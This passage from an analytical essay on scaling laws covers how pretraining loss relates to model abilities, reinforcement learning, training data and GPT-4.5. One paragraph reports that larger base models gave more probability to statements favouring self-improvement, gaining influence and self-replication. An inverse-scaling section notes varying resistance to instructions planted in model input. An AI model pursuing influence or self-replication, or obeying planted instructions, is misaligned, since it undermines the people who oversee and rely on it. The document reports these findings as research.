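The team also made a forecast it couldn't check. Llama 2 models with up to 70 billion parameters solved less than 0.2 per cent of the problems in APPS, a hard programming benchmark. After fine-tuning them, the team predicted that models trained on the same data would begin to succeed at a loss about 0.15 nats lower. It estimated that reaching this loss would take about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion.

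Snell and colleagues don't know why fine-tuning shifts the threshold. It may bring out an ability the model already has, or it may speed up a change that more pretraining would have caused. Either way, the loss at which an ability appears depends on what developers do after pretraining. A model can therefore seem to lack an ability only because nobody has trained it to use what it has learned.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities or sharpen old ones?

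Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably. If reinforcement learning only improves reliability, the base model's coverage limits what the trained model can do, and better pretraining is the main way to raise that limit. If it can also build new abilities from simpler skills, developers can exceed that limit without lowering the pretraining loss further.

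Yue and colleagues made the main case for sharpening by comparing base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on maths, code and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of maths and science problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. On AIME, a hard school maths competition, a base model could also solve nearly every problem that its trained version solved.

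In one training run, accuracy with a single attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell. This can happen if the model comes to use mostly methods that usually work and drops the unusual ones that a few problems need. By contrast, training a model on worked solutions from a stronger model raised its score at every number of attempts, so pass@k can detect a wider range of abilities.

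With many attempts, however, a model can get the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23 per cent of the time. Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on the AIME problems that it rarely solved, and found a valid solution for five of the six they could judge. They saw the same pattern in programming, where guessing almost never produces a program that passes every test. Luck probably doesn't explain the result, though the mathematics checks covered only a few problems.

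As in the dispute over emergent abilities, the choice of test can make an ability look new, in this case because the test allows too few attempts. A base model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of solving a problem would probably fail with 256 attempts and almost certainly succeed with 100,000. If training raised the chance to one half, users would benefit just as much whichever test researchers had used, since few users can sample and check 100,000 answers.

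### Combining skills

The best evidence for new abilities comes from problems that combine skills the model already has. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), Park, Kaur and Arora trained models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, the models solved puzzles with more numbers than those in training and used arrangements of steps that they had not seen there. Pass@k alone would not have shown this, because it counts right answers however the model reached them.

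*Composition-RL* (2026) describes training on pairs of maths problems in which solving the second requires the answer to the first. On chains of three problems, a 4-billion-parameter model trained on pairs scored 69 per cent, compared with 40 per cent after ordinary reinforcement learning on single problems. Models with 8, 14 and 30 billion parameters also improved, by 10 to 27 points.

Training a model on separate skills often doesn't teach it to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained by reinforcement learning often scored above 69 per cent on each of two skills but nearly always failed on problems that needed both. Their accuracy also stayed near zero in most tests that called for a new strategy. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), training on combined tasks improved the single skills, but training on single skills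 didn't reliably improve performance on combinations.

Even training directly on combined problems can fail. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models that had seen two-part problems during fine-tuning learned to solve problems with three to five parts through reinforcement learning. Models that knew the individual skills but had seen no combined problems didn't improve. This conflicts with a 2025 experiment by Yuan and colleagues, in which reinforcement learning did teach a model to combine skills it already had. The failure may have occurred because a model with no practice at combining skills almost never solves a three-part problem, so it earns no rewards to learn from.

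*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) supports that explanation with a controlled experiment. Reinforcement learning raised pass@128 only when pretraining had left room for improvement and the training problems were difficult but not out of reach. A model sometimes solves such problems, and better pretraining should increase the number of hard problems it can sometimes solve.

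### What changes inside an answer

In October 2026, Zhang, Lu and colleagues tested what reinforcement learning had changed in Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. They ran the base and trained versions side by side on 120 AIME problems. Where the two models' top-ranked next tokens differed, a program used the trained model's token, and everywhere else it sampled from the base model. This hybrid took only about 4 per cent of its tokens from the trained model but recovered 90.5 per cent of the gain from reinforcement learning. The table shows results from a separate run with more attempts.

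| Attempts | Base model | After reinforcement learning | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 54.7% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |

The trained model's lead had disappeared by 256 attempts, as Yue and colleagues would expect. But the hybrid solved more problems than the trained model, so the choices learned in reinforcement learning are useful even without the narrowing that came with it. The hybrid's lead over the base model is less certain, because the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −0.3 to 10.7 points. Zhang and colleagues say their results don't prove that reinforcement learning creates ways of reasoning that the base model lacked.

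Their other tests show that the gain isn't sharpening in the strict sense of making likely answers more likely. A sampling method that does this to the base model raised its score by about 2 points on an easier set of maths problems, but gave no consistent gain on AIME. Making the base model start every answer with "Alright", as the trained model does, recovered 35 per cent of the gain. Forcing it to write "Wait" at fixed kinds of places, to imitate how the trained model stops to check, cut its score by more than half, so the trained model seems to have learned when a check is useful.

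On easy puzzles in the chess study, reinforcement learning mainly raised the probability of correct moves that the fine-tuned model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes lifted a correct move from a probability below 5 per cent into the model's top three, but it also raised the probability of some wrong moves. Shen and colleagues suggest that these opposing effects explain why the score with 16 attempts barely rose.

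The evidence so far suggests that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model reliable at what it could already do occasionally, and that the main exception is combining skills. But this evidence comes from small models and fairly short training. The largest model that Yue and colleagues tested had 32 billion parameters, and they left open whether a model trained with much more reinforcement learning would eventually overtake its base model.

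## When models with the same loss differ in ability

Most of the evidence that loss predicts ability comes from models trained on the same text. When the training text differs, models with the same loss can get quite different test scores. Comparing losses can also be misleading if two developers measure them differently.

### Making two losses comparable

Loss per token depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, so a fair comparison needs bits per byte, the unit that Bhagia and colleagues used. Suppose Model A's tokenizer averages 4 bytes of text per token and Model B's averages 5. On the same text, A has a loss of 1.80 nats per token and B has 2.10. Dividing each loss by bytes per token and by ln 2 gives 0.65 bits per byte for A and 0.61 for B, so B is the better predictor. Yet A's loss per token is 0.30 nats lower, a gap nearly 20 times the drop in the reference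 step.

Comparing models at the same loss also requires measuring that loss on the same text, and the choice of text can decide which model looks better. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalyzed models that Gadre and colleagues had trained on either C4 or RedPajama. When loss was measured on C4, the two groups followed the same curve on HellaSwag. When it was measured on computer code, the C4 models seemed far better, because they reached the same scores at a higher loss. RedPajama contains code and C4 is a collection of web pages, so the C4 models were probably worse at predicting code, which HellaSwag doesn't require. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, the RedPajama models looked better when loss was measured on C4, but the C4 models looked better when it was measured on code.

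### How often scores follow a simple curve

Gadre and colleagues had related loss to average benchmark error with an exponential curve. Lourie, Hu and Cho checked the 46 tasks in that study one at a time, and only 18 of them, or 39 per cent, closely followed such a curve. The paper calls this linear scaling, because the points form a straight line once the loss has been put through an exponential. It sorts the tasks into six kinds:

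| Kind of scaling | What happens to the score as loss falls |
|---|---|
| Predictable | Improves along the expected curve |
| Noisy | Improves, but with a lot of scatter |
| Breakthrough | Stays flat, then rises steeply |
| Nonmonotonic | Changes direction |
| Trendless | Shows no clear pattern |
| Inverse | Gets worse |

Loss is still informative on some of the other 28 tasks. For example, a breakthrough can follow the S-shaped curve that other teams have fitted successfully.

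The experimental setup can also change how performance on a task relates to loss. Ten of the tasks also appear in a study by Magnusson and colleagues, and Lourie, Hu and Cho plotted the performance of both sets of models against loss on C4. Performance on CommonsenseQA changed direction in the first set but followed a clean curve in the second, where the questions had more answer options. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed a trend in the first set but none in the second, because the second set's models covered too narrow a range of losses.

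*Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (Held, Hall and colleagues, 2025) argues that most of these irregularities come from how researchers ask and score the questions. It compares three formats on MMLU, using R² to measure how closely the loss on the answers followed scale.

| Format | R² | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Show the options, score the letter | 0.28 | 82.0% |
| Hide the options, score the answer's text | 0.68 | 57.7% |
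| Show the options, score the letter and text together | 0.61 | 81.3% |

The third format keeps nearly all the accuracy and most of the regularity, and the paper reports that the same approach works on several other tasks. But the team tried different formats and kept one that gave smooth curves, so the smoothness isn't independent evidence that loss predicts ability in general. The comparison does show that a poor format can hide a regular trend.

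### The training text sets the curve

To study the effect of training text, researchers plot a model's loss on one kind of text against its loss on another. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, found that these points follow a shifted power law:

$$L_y \approx K\,(L_x - E_x)^{\kappa} + E_y$$

Here Lₓ is the loss on general text and L_y is the loss on some other text, or on the right answers to a test. Eₓ and E_y are the lowest losses that unlimited training on the model's own kind of data could reach, and K and κ are fitted constants. The team trained 528 models, 88 on each of six datasets, including one entirely of code. Curves fitted to runs of up to 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP gave good predictions for models trained with 20 times more compute.

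If κ is above 1, each further drop of the same size in general loss lowers the other loss by less. This happened when models trained on web pages with little code were tested on code. On many benchmarks κ was below 1, so each further drop in general loss lowered the task loss by more. Brandfonbrener and colleagues suggest that the training text contains little material like these tests, and that models learn it only when they are larger or have trained longer.

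These increasing returns are per nat of loss and don't carry over to compute. As an invented example, take K = 1 and κ = 0.5, with the reducible losses from the refitted Chinchilla law. Ten times more compute than GPT-3 would lower the general loss by 0.060 nats and the task loss by 0.078. The reference step, a later tenfold increase, would lower them by 0.016 and 0.040. In that later step, each nat of general loss lowers the task loss about twice as much, but the task loss falls only half as far in total.

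The floor E_y also depends on the training text. Even with unlimited compute, a model trained on web pages would still predict code worse than one trained on code.

In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of plot to find out what moves the curve. They compared more than 6,000 checkpoints from models that differed in training text, tokenizer, architecture, size, context length or optimiser settings. Changing the training text moved the curve a long way, while the other changes usually moved it little or not at all. The table shows six of their models, each with about 420 million parameters and trained on 8 billion tokens. Llama is a transformer, while Mamba is a state-space model, which keeps a running summary of the text instead of looking back at every earlier token.

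| Training text | Model | Average loss on general text | Loss on HellaSwag answers | Loss on MMLU answers | Average loss on five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.01 | 2.14 | 3.88 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 3.02 | 2.24 | 4.04 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 3.41 | 3.23 | 4.51 | 4.70 |
| The Pile | Llama | 3.41 | 3.26 | 4.46 | 4.68 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 2.94 | 5.04 | 4.75 |
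| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 2.95 | 5.33 | 4.78 |

The two architectures give similar results when trained on the same text. The models trained on The Pile, a mixture of many sources, have the lowest general loss but do much worse on the tests than those trained on FineWeb-Edu, which contains web pages selected for educational value. The C4 models have about the same general loss as the FineWeb-Edu models, but their test loss is 0.7 to 0.9 higher. Much of that gap comes from MMLU, where the losses are unstable (slightly smaller FineWeb-Edu models had losses of 3.26 and 3.52), but the FineWeb-Edu models also have the lowest average loss on the other four tests.

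Models trained on the same text are only roughly alike. The two FineWeb-Edu models differ by 0.16 in average test loss, which is ten times the drop in the reference step, and the one with the lower general loss has the higher test loss. Some public models also deviated from the expected curve, possibly because they use the same parameters to read tokens and to predict them. Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured the loss on right answers, so their models could still differ in accuracy because of the probabilities they assigned to the wrong options.

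### How both results can be true

Lourie, Hu and Cho tested whether scores follow a simple curve as loss falls. Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested whether different models follow the same curve, whatever its shape. Suppose every model trained on a certain text scores 40 per cent at a loss of 2.6, 35 per cent at 2.5 and 60 per cent at 2.4. Models with equal loss then have equal scores, but nobody could have predicted the third score from the first two. Lourie, Hu and Cho saw one collection overtake another among models trained on different text, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues also found that the training text matters.

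In *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), which shares its first author with the 39 per cent study, Lourie and colleagues accept both results. They argue that loss fully captures ability as long as the training data stays the same, even when nobody can predict the ability in advance. They tested two versions of the transformer at sizes up to 134 million parameters, and both followed the same trend on several easy benchmarks. This supports using loss to compare designs, but it is little help in judging whether the match is close enough to interpret a difference of 0.016 nats between frontier models.

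### Uneven gains behind one average

Even with fixed training data, some subjects improve faster than others. Held and colleagues measure this with the ratio of two losses:

$$\frac{L_{\text{group}}(C)}{L_{\text{baseline}}(C)} = \gamma\,C^{\Delta\beta}$$

C is training compute and γ sets the initial gap. If the group starts behind, a negative Δβ means it is catching up and a positive one means it is falling further behind.

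They trained 255 models with 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP, 85 on each of three collections of text. They then compared MMLU results in STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) with those in other subject groups. The table shows how far each group trailed STEM at the smallest and largest compute budgets.

| Training text | Humanities | Social sciences | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonPile | 29% → under 5% | 16% → under 5% | 19% → under 5% |
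| DCLM | 21% → 12% | 8% → 2% | 4% → 0% |
| Nemotron-CC | 21% → 4% | 9% → 0% | 8% → 0% |

In the Nemotron-CC models, the loss on humanities questions fell from 3.16 to 1.61, while the loss on STEM questions fell from 2.45 to 1.56. Anyone who tracked only the average loss would have underestimated the improvement in the humanities and overestimated it in STEM.

More compute narrowed some performance gaps between varieties of English and widened others. For every tenfold increase in compute, performance on Canadian English gained 0.3 to 0.5 per cent on American English, while performance on Nigerian English fell a further 0.3 to 0.8 per cent behind and on Sri Lankan English a further 0.5 to 0.9 per cent. Across ten varieties, models improved faster on those with more English speakers online (a correlation of about 0.83). The gaps changed when the team made models larger, but hardly changed when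 it trained a model of fixed size on more text. Two models could therefore reach the same average loss, one through size and the other through more text, and have slightly different strengths.

The team also measured how much probability models gave to answers that express risky attitudes. Models trained with more compute gave more probability to answers in favour of self-improvement, gaining influence and self-replication, and about the same or less to answers in favour of scheming or resisting correction. These were small base models completing written statements, so the result doesn't show how an agent would behave.

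All these trends stop at 10²⁰ FLOP, and the reference step begins at five million times that. The ratio formula also has no floors, so it can't hold indefinitely. If it did, a group that was catching up would eventually overtake the baseline and keep pulling ahead.

### Differences that appear after further training

Two models can predict text equally well and still respond differently to later training. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) deliberately created such models in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*. They generated text from a random grammar so they could calculate the lowest possible loss, 3.196 nats. They trained small models to fill in missing words, then trained a simple classifier on each model's internal representations to identify parts of a sentence's structure.

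| Predictor | Loss (nats) | Accuracy on task A | Accuracy on task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Model trained to transfer badly | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Table of the true probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The perfect predictor did worst. It gives the right probability for every word but has none of the intermediate features that a trained network learns and a classifier can use.

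Larger models also beat smaller ones with nearly the same loss, by up to 6.9 points. Liu and colleagues attribute this to flatness, which is how little the loss rises when the parameters change slightly. They prove, under some assumptions, that the randomness in ordinary training pushes a model towards flatter solutions, and a larger network has flatter solutions available. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found no such effect of size, but they tested the models' own predictions without further training.

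Liu and colleagues trained models with at most 730 million parameters on simplified text, to predict masked words instead of next tokens. The differences were clearest when the models' loss was almost at its floor. The ordinary model in the table was within 0.25 per cent of that floor, while the reference step begins about 2.5 per cent above the estimated floor for real text.

A base model with lower loss can even be worse after fine-tuning. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, took checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, and fine-tuned them to follow instructions. The base model kept improving throughout pretraining. But after fine-tuning, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3 per cent worse than the one trained on 2.3 trillion on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions. It also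 did about 2 per cent worse on science questions, and performed at the level of a checkpoint with half the pretraining.

The two checkpoints came from different points in a single run, so their learning rates differed. To rule out learning rate as the cause, Springer and colleagues trained much smaller models separately for different lengths of time and added random noise to their parameters. The same amount of noise did more damage to models that had trained for longer, and so did fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate. Beyond some point, this added fragility outweighs the gains from more pretraining. Gentler fine-tuning does less damage but limits what the model can learn.

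This probably doesn't affect the reference step, which has about 15 training tokens per parameter. OLMo-1B had about 3,000, and a 7-billion-parameter model with about 430 showed no such decline. The problem is more relevant to small models with very long pretraining.

### Tasks on which better predictors do worse

On some tasks, performance falls as the loss improves, which researchers call inverse scaling. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, ran a public contest to find such tasks and tested the entries on models with between 10¹⁸ and 10²³ FLOP of training. They received 99 entries and awarded 11 prizes, all of the lowest grade because no entry met the criteria for a higher one. People found the winning tasks easy. The paper suggests four causes:

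| Suspected cause | Example |
|---|---|
| Memorised text overrides the instruction | Repeat a sentence exactly, including its spelling mistake |
| The model imitates bad patterns in its training text | Conclude that P is false from "if P then Q" and "Q is false" |
| The task resembles an easier one | Answer a question after someone has added "not" to it |
| The examples in the prompt mislead | Judge whether a bet was wise, after examples in which every wise bet won |

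The spelling task shows how this can happen. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what people usually write, and people usually write "priors", not "prios". A larger model has learned this more firmly, so it is more likely to correct the mistake the user asked it to copy.

Later models did better on many of these tasks. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) found that on six of the eleven, accuracy fell with scale and then rose again in the largest models. With one worked example in the prompt, accuracy on every task either followed this U shape or stayed flat, and on many tasks it rose steadily with scale when the models wrote out their reasoning. But McKenzie and colleagues found that models got better and then worse at ignoring instructions planted in their input as they grew larger. GPT-4 still corrected a spelling mistake that it was supposed to repeat.

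The contest offered cash for unusual cases, so its entries can't be used to estimate how common they are. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a survey from October 2026, still describes inverse scaling as an exception to the general improvement. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) presents a related problem, in which accuracy on some tasks falls as models use more computation for longer reasoning.

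### Forecasting a model trained on new data

A forecaster who uses earlier models to fit a curve from loss to test score assumes that the next model will learn from similar text. Developers rarely keep their data fixed, and the reference step would make that especially hard because it needs three times as much text. They might add more code, text written by other models, or web pages they had previously rejected.

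Scores will then be higher than the old curve predicts if the new text is closer to the material in the tests, but they could be lower if a developer adds poor text just to reach the required quantity. In the comparison of C4 with FineWeb-Edu, changing the training text changed average test loss by over 40 times the drop in the reference step, while general loss stayed about the same. Those models were tiny, but the comparison suggests that changes in data could easily outweigh the effect a forecaster is trying to predict.

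Small experiments can recover some of the lost accuracy. Brandfonbrener and colleagues trained as few as eight models on a new collection and used them to convert an existing scaling law to the new data. The converted law predicted loss substantially better than a law fitted to the eight models alone. They also had some success predicting the loss on test answers, though they checked their predictions only on models of up to 3.3 billion parameters. To forecast a test score, a developer would still need to know how that loss relates to accuracy. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues restrict their method to changes in the model, because they cannot reliably forecast from small runs how a change of data will affect large ones.

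## What the predicted loss drop of a gigawatt-scale run implies

The closest precedent is GPT-4.5. OpenAI released it in February 2025 and published its results. In the system card, OpenAI (2025) called it the company's largest and most knowledgeable model, with more pretraining than GPT-4o. The blogger tmychow estimates that pretraining took about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 and ten times that for GPT-4.5. Under the refitted Chinchilla law, two compute-optimal runs of those sizes differ by 0.027 nats, or 1.4 per cent of the loss, which is somewhat more than the 0.016 nats of the reference step.

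### What GPT-4.5 gained

The scores in this table come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025). GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 answer directly, while o3-mini is a small reasoning model that works through the problem in writing before answering. For comparison, the last column is a rough estimate of how ten times more compute would change GPT-4o's score. It uses the benchmark formula of Krajewski and colleagues and assumes that the extra compute multiplies −ln(accuracy) by 0.66, the same factor as for the reducible loss.

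| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini (high) | Yardstick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.2% | 62.5% | – | 53% |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% | 66% |
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% | 21% |
| MMMLU (exam questions in many languages) | 81.5% | 85.1% | 81.1% | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% | 46% |
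| SWE-Lancer Diamond (freelance programming jobs) | 23.3% | 32.6% | 10.8% | 38% |

GPT-4.5 beat the yardstick on facts, science and maths, and fell short of it on exam questions and programming. The comparison is loose, because OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4o's training compute and changed its post-training methods between the two models. Still, the gains of 4 to 27 points are about what one would expect from a tenfold increase in compute, and much larger than a 1.4 per cent drop in loss might suggest.

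GPT-4.5's factual accuracy improved mostly because it knew more. It gave wrong answers to 37.1 per cent of the SimpleQA questions, down from 61.8 per cent for GPT-4o. Right and wrong answers together make up nearly 100 per cent for both models, so GPT-4.5 had not become more willing to admit that it didn't know. *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big* reports that GPT-4.5 had a hallucination rate of 0.19 on another test, compared with 0.52 for GPT-4o and 0.20 for the reasoning model o1.

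Human testers had a milder preference, choosing GPT-4.5's answers over GPT-4o's in 57 to 63 per cent of comparisons, depending on the kind of question.

### Steady returns and a disappointing model

On the day of the release, Kantrowitz (2025), in *OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen*, asked Chen whether the returns to more compute and data were tailing off. Chen replied, "No, we are seeing the same returns". He said OpenAI had projected the model's performance from all its earlier models, and the result matched the projection for another order of magnitude. His order of magnitude combined more compute with more efficient training, so it isn't quite the same as ten times more FLOP.

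In an outside check, tmychow reached a similar conclusion. He or she used eight Llama 3 models, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, to relate pretraining compute to benchmark scores, then extended the trend to GPT-4.5's compute. GPT-4.5 scored on or above the trend. Meta released the Llama models within eight months, so training methods had little time to change between them. They had more time to change before GPT-4.5, and a reader commented that post-training had become more effective and perhaps more focused on the tests developers care about. Comparing base models would be cleaner, but OpenAI hasn't released GPT-4.5's.

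Both claims are compatible with diminishing returns in the ordinary sense, because "the same returns" means the same gain for each tenfold increase, and each tenfold increase costs ten times as much as the one before. Users also paid more for GPT-4.5. Lockwood lists it at $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, which is 15 and 10 times the price of one version of GPT-4o, and Fortune (2025) puts the difference at 15 to 30 times. Fortune also reports that OpenAI called GPT-4.5 "not a frontier model" in its technical paper, then deleted the line within hours.

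GPT-4.5's high prices and cool reception suggest that lowering loss had become an expensive way to improve a model. By tmychow's account, o3-mini was 50 times cheaper and still did better on the tests OpenAI showed at GPT-4.5's launch. A month and a half later, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5. Lockwood called the model a nail in the coffin for scaling laws, but its prices and reception are poor evidence for that, because scaling laws predict loss and OpenAI's team said it had predicted the loss successfully.

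GPT-4.5 also looked less impressive because of the models it was compared with. GPT-4 had directly followed GPT-3.5, but GPT-4.5 came after two years of improved models. According to tmychow, better data and post-training had made the best models of mid-2024 at least comparable to GPT-4, though they were four to eight times smaller. Comparing GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o therefore meant comparing extra pretraining with two years of other improvements. In *OpenAI just released GPT-5—it just didn’t call it that*, Lee (2025) took the result as a sign of both the power and the limits of pretrained models.

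### What the team said about test loss

In a recorded conversation about the training run, excerpted by Lockwood, a member of the GPT-4.5 team said that the scaling law lets them predict test loss, and that lower test loss "magically" brings greater intelligence in ways that are hard to pin down. A speaker in the same excerpts credits the model's common sense and grasp of nuance to "the few extra bits" of test loss. "Bits" is loose here, since 0.027 nats is only 0.04 bits per token, though this adds up to about 40 bits over a thousand tokens.

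One speaker also suggested that loss falls slowly because the concepts that matter are scattered thinly through the world's data, following a power law. The remark appears in Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a set of machine-made notes on the conversation. It resembles the theory of Michaud and colleagues, in which models learn skills in order from most to least common. It also fits GPT-4.5's scores, since short factual questions test the kind of knowledge that appears only a few times in the training text. The team found this explanation plausible, but the remark is not a test of it.

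The GPT-4.5 team could predict the model's loss much better than its abilities. According to Deciphr AI's notes, the model had nuanced abilities that nobody had expected, and different parts of the work scaled in surprising ways.

OpenAI has to choose its test text carefully to measure such small differences. Lockwood's excerpts describe the company's private codebase as its best held-out text, because nobody outside could have copied it into the training data. With public text, a change that only helps a model memorise would look like an increase in intelligence. The team also said that GPT-4.5 was the first model for which data limited them more than compute, at least in some respects. The 110 trillion tokens of fresh text that the reference step assumes may therefore be hard to obtain.

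### Why OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI explains this by comparing the gains from scaling up pretraining and post-training. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times more compute for pretraining than for post-training. Then they learned how to scale up the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models, and found that tripling the compute for post-training helped at least as much as tripling it for pretraining.

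Epoch AI illustrates the difference with a model that costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. Tripling the pretraining would add $400 million to the cost, while tripling the post-training would add $4 million. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the new methods could match the performance of the old ones with a tenth of the pretraining, which would cost $20 million instead of $200 million.

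OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks this would have taken too long, because reinforcement learning requires many experiments and each one is slower and more expensive on a large model. OpenAI was also short of suitable training problems, and rivals, especially Anthropic in programming, were pressing it to release something soon. GPT-5 was therefore probably the best model OpenAI could build in the time it had, so it is weak evidence of how well the same post-training would have worked on a larger base model.

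Post-training could not keep producing gains with relatively little compute. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute grows tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would go from one hundredth of pretraining compute to matching it in eight months, and from then on tripling it would take as much additional compute as tripling pretraining. For this reason, Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, unless a shortage of text or training problems prevented it.

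### Pretraining since GPT-5

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't seem to have published how much compute they used to train their leading 2026 models, so the prediction is hard to check directly.

OpenAI has released something more relevant, though. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of a series of the company's base models and proposed loss as a common measure for comparing developers and setting safety standards. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, describes three features of the graph:

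- GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, almost three years older.
- GPT-4.5 did better than its immediate successors, at about the level of GPT-5.5.
- Loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3, and GPT-6.2 is far ahead of GPT-5.2, with an unreleased model further ahead still.

If the graph is accurate, almost all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and reasoning, as thezvi concludes, and pretraining has since started to contribute again. The renewed fall in loss doesn't necessarily come from larger runs, because better data and training methods also lower loss. A METR staff member, writing in a personal capacity, considered loss a better measure than compute for this reason.

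The flat stretch may be partly a measurement artefact. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI switched to a tokenizer whose tokens tend to cover more text, which can hide an improvement when loss is measured per token. It is unclear whether the graph corrects for this. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve comes from the measurement. thezvi doubts this but notes that OpenAI admitted the held-out text was small.

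### Converting the reference step into ability

The reference step has no published loss or test scores, so any estimate of its effect has to rely on assumptions. The table applies each of the main mechanisms to the same drop of 0.016 nats, which is 34 per cent of the reducible loss.

| What improves | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of each correct token | The gain is equal on all text | 1.6% higher |
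| Score on a four-option test with a steep curve | Slope of 20 per nat, and task loss falls by 0.016 nats | At most 6 points |
| Score on a four-option test with a gentler curve | Slope of 3.9 per nat, as on HellaSwag | At most about 1 point |
| Score on tasks with one strict pass mark | −ln(accuracy) falls by 34% | At most 15 points |
| Length of task that a model finishes half the time | Errors per step fall by 34%, and the model repairs none | 1.5 times longer |
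| Attempts per success on a problem solved once in 10,000 tries | −ln(success rate) falls by 34% | From 10,000 to about 450 |
| Number of separate skills | Models learn skills one at a time, from common to rare | Two to three times as many |

The results for multiple-choice tests are small because they are based on the assumption that the loss on the right answers falls only as much as the loss on general text, but it may fall several times faster. Extending the fits by Bhagia and colleagues to the reference step gives a drop of about 0.085 nats in the loss on MMLU's right answers. A drop that large could add 30 points on a test with a slope of 20 per nat, but it would add about 2 on MMLU, where they measured a much gentler slope.

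The results for strict pass marks, horizon length and attempts all come from the same assumption, though they look very different. If −ln p shrinks by a third, a success rate of 50 per cent rises to 63, a rate of 10 per cent rises to 22, and a rate of 1 in 10,000 rises to 1 in 450. The same improvement looks modest on tasks a model often completes and large on tasks it almost never completes. Someone who uses the model for routine work might hardly notice the improvement, but a developer about to start reinforcement learning on problems with a success rate of 1 in 10,000 would get 22 times as many right answers to reward.

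Nobody has shown that −ln p on useful tasks falls at the same rate as the reducible loss, and GPT-4.5's scores suggest that the rate varies by task. If GPT-4o is a fair baseline, GPT-4.5's −ln p was about 0.42 times GPT-4o's on AIME 2024, 0.49 times on SimpleQA and 0.82 times on SWE-bench Verified, compared with the assumed 0.66. These ratios would correspond to horizons 2.4, 2.0 and 1.2 times as long. The AIME figure is the least certain because the test has only 30 problems.

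The estimate for rare skills is the most open-ended. Suppose a skill matters for one token in a million, and learning it raises the probability of the right token from 1 to 90 per cent. Learning the skill then lowers the average loss by 4.5 millionths of a nat, so a drop of 0.016 nats could come from learning about 3,500 such skills. The drop would be the same size whether the skills were ways of finding an error in a proof or the populations of 3,500 small towns. Which skills the model learns next depends on the training text, which a developer can choose.

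### Comparison with measured progress

Measured abilities have grown much faster than any of these estimates would suggest. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates that GPT-4 completes 3.5-minute tasks half the time, and that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released two years later, does the same with 60-minute tasks, which are 17 times as long. According to Epoch AI, Claude 3.7 Sonnet used less than three times GPT-4's training compute.

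If errors per step fell in proportion to the reducible loss, three times more compute would lengthen the horizon by a factor of only 1.2. Forethought cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three each year. With two years of such progress, the increase would be equivalent to 27 times more compute, but this would still lengthen the horizon by a factor of only 1.8, which leaves more than a ninefold increase unexplained.

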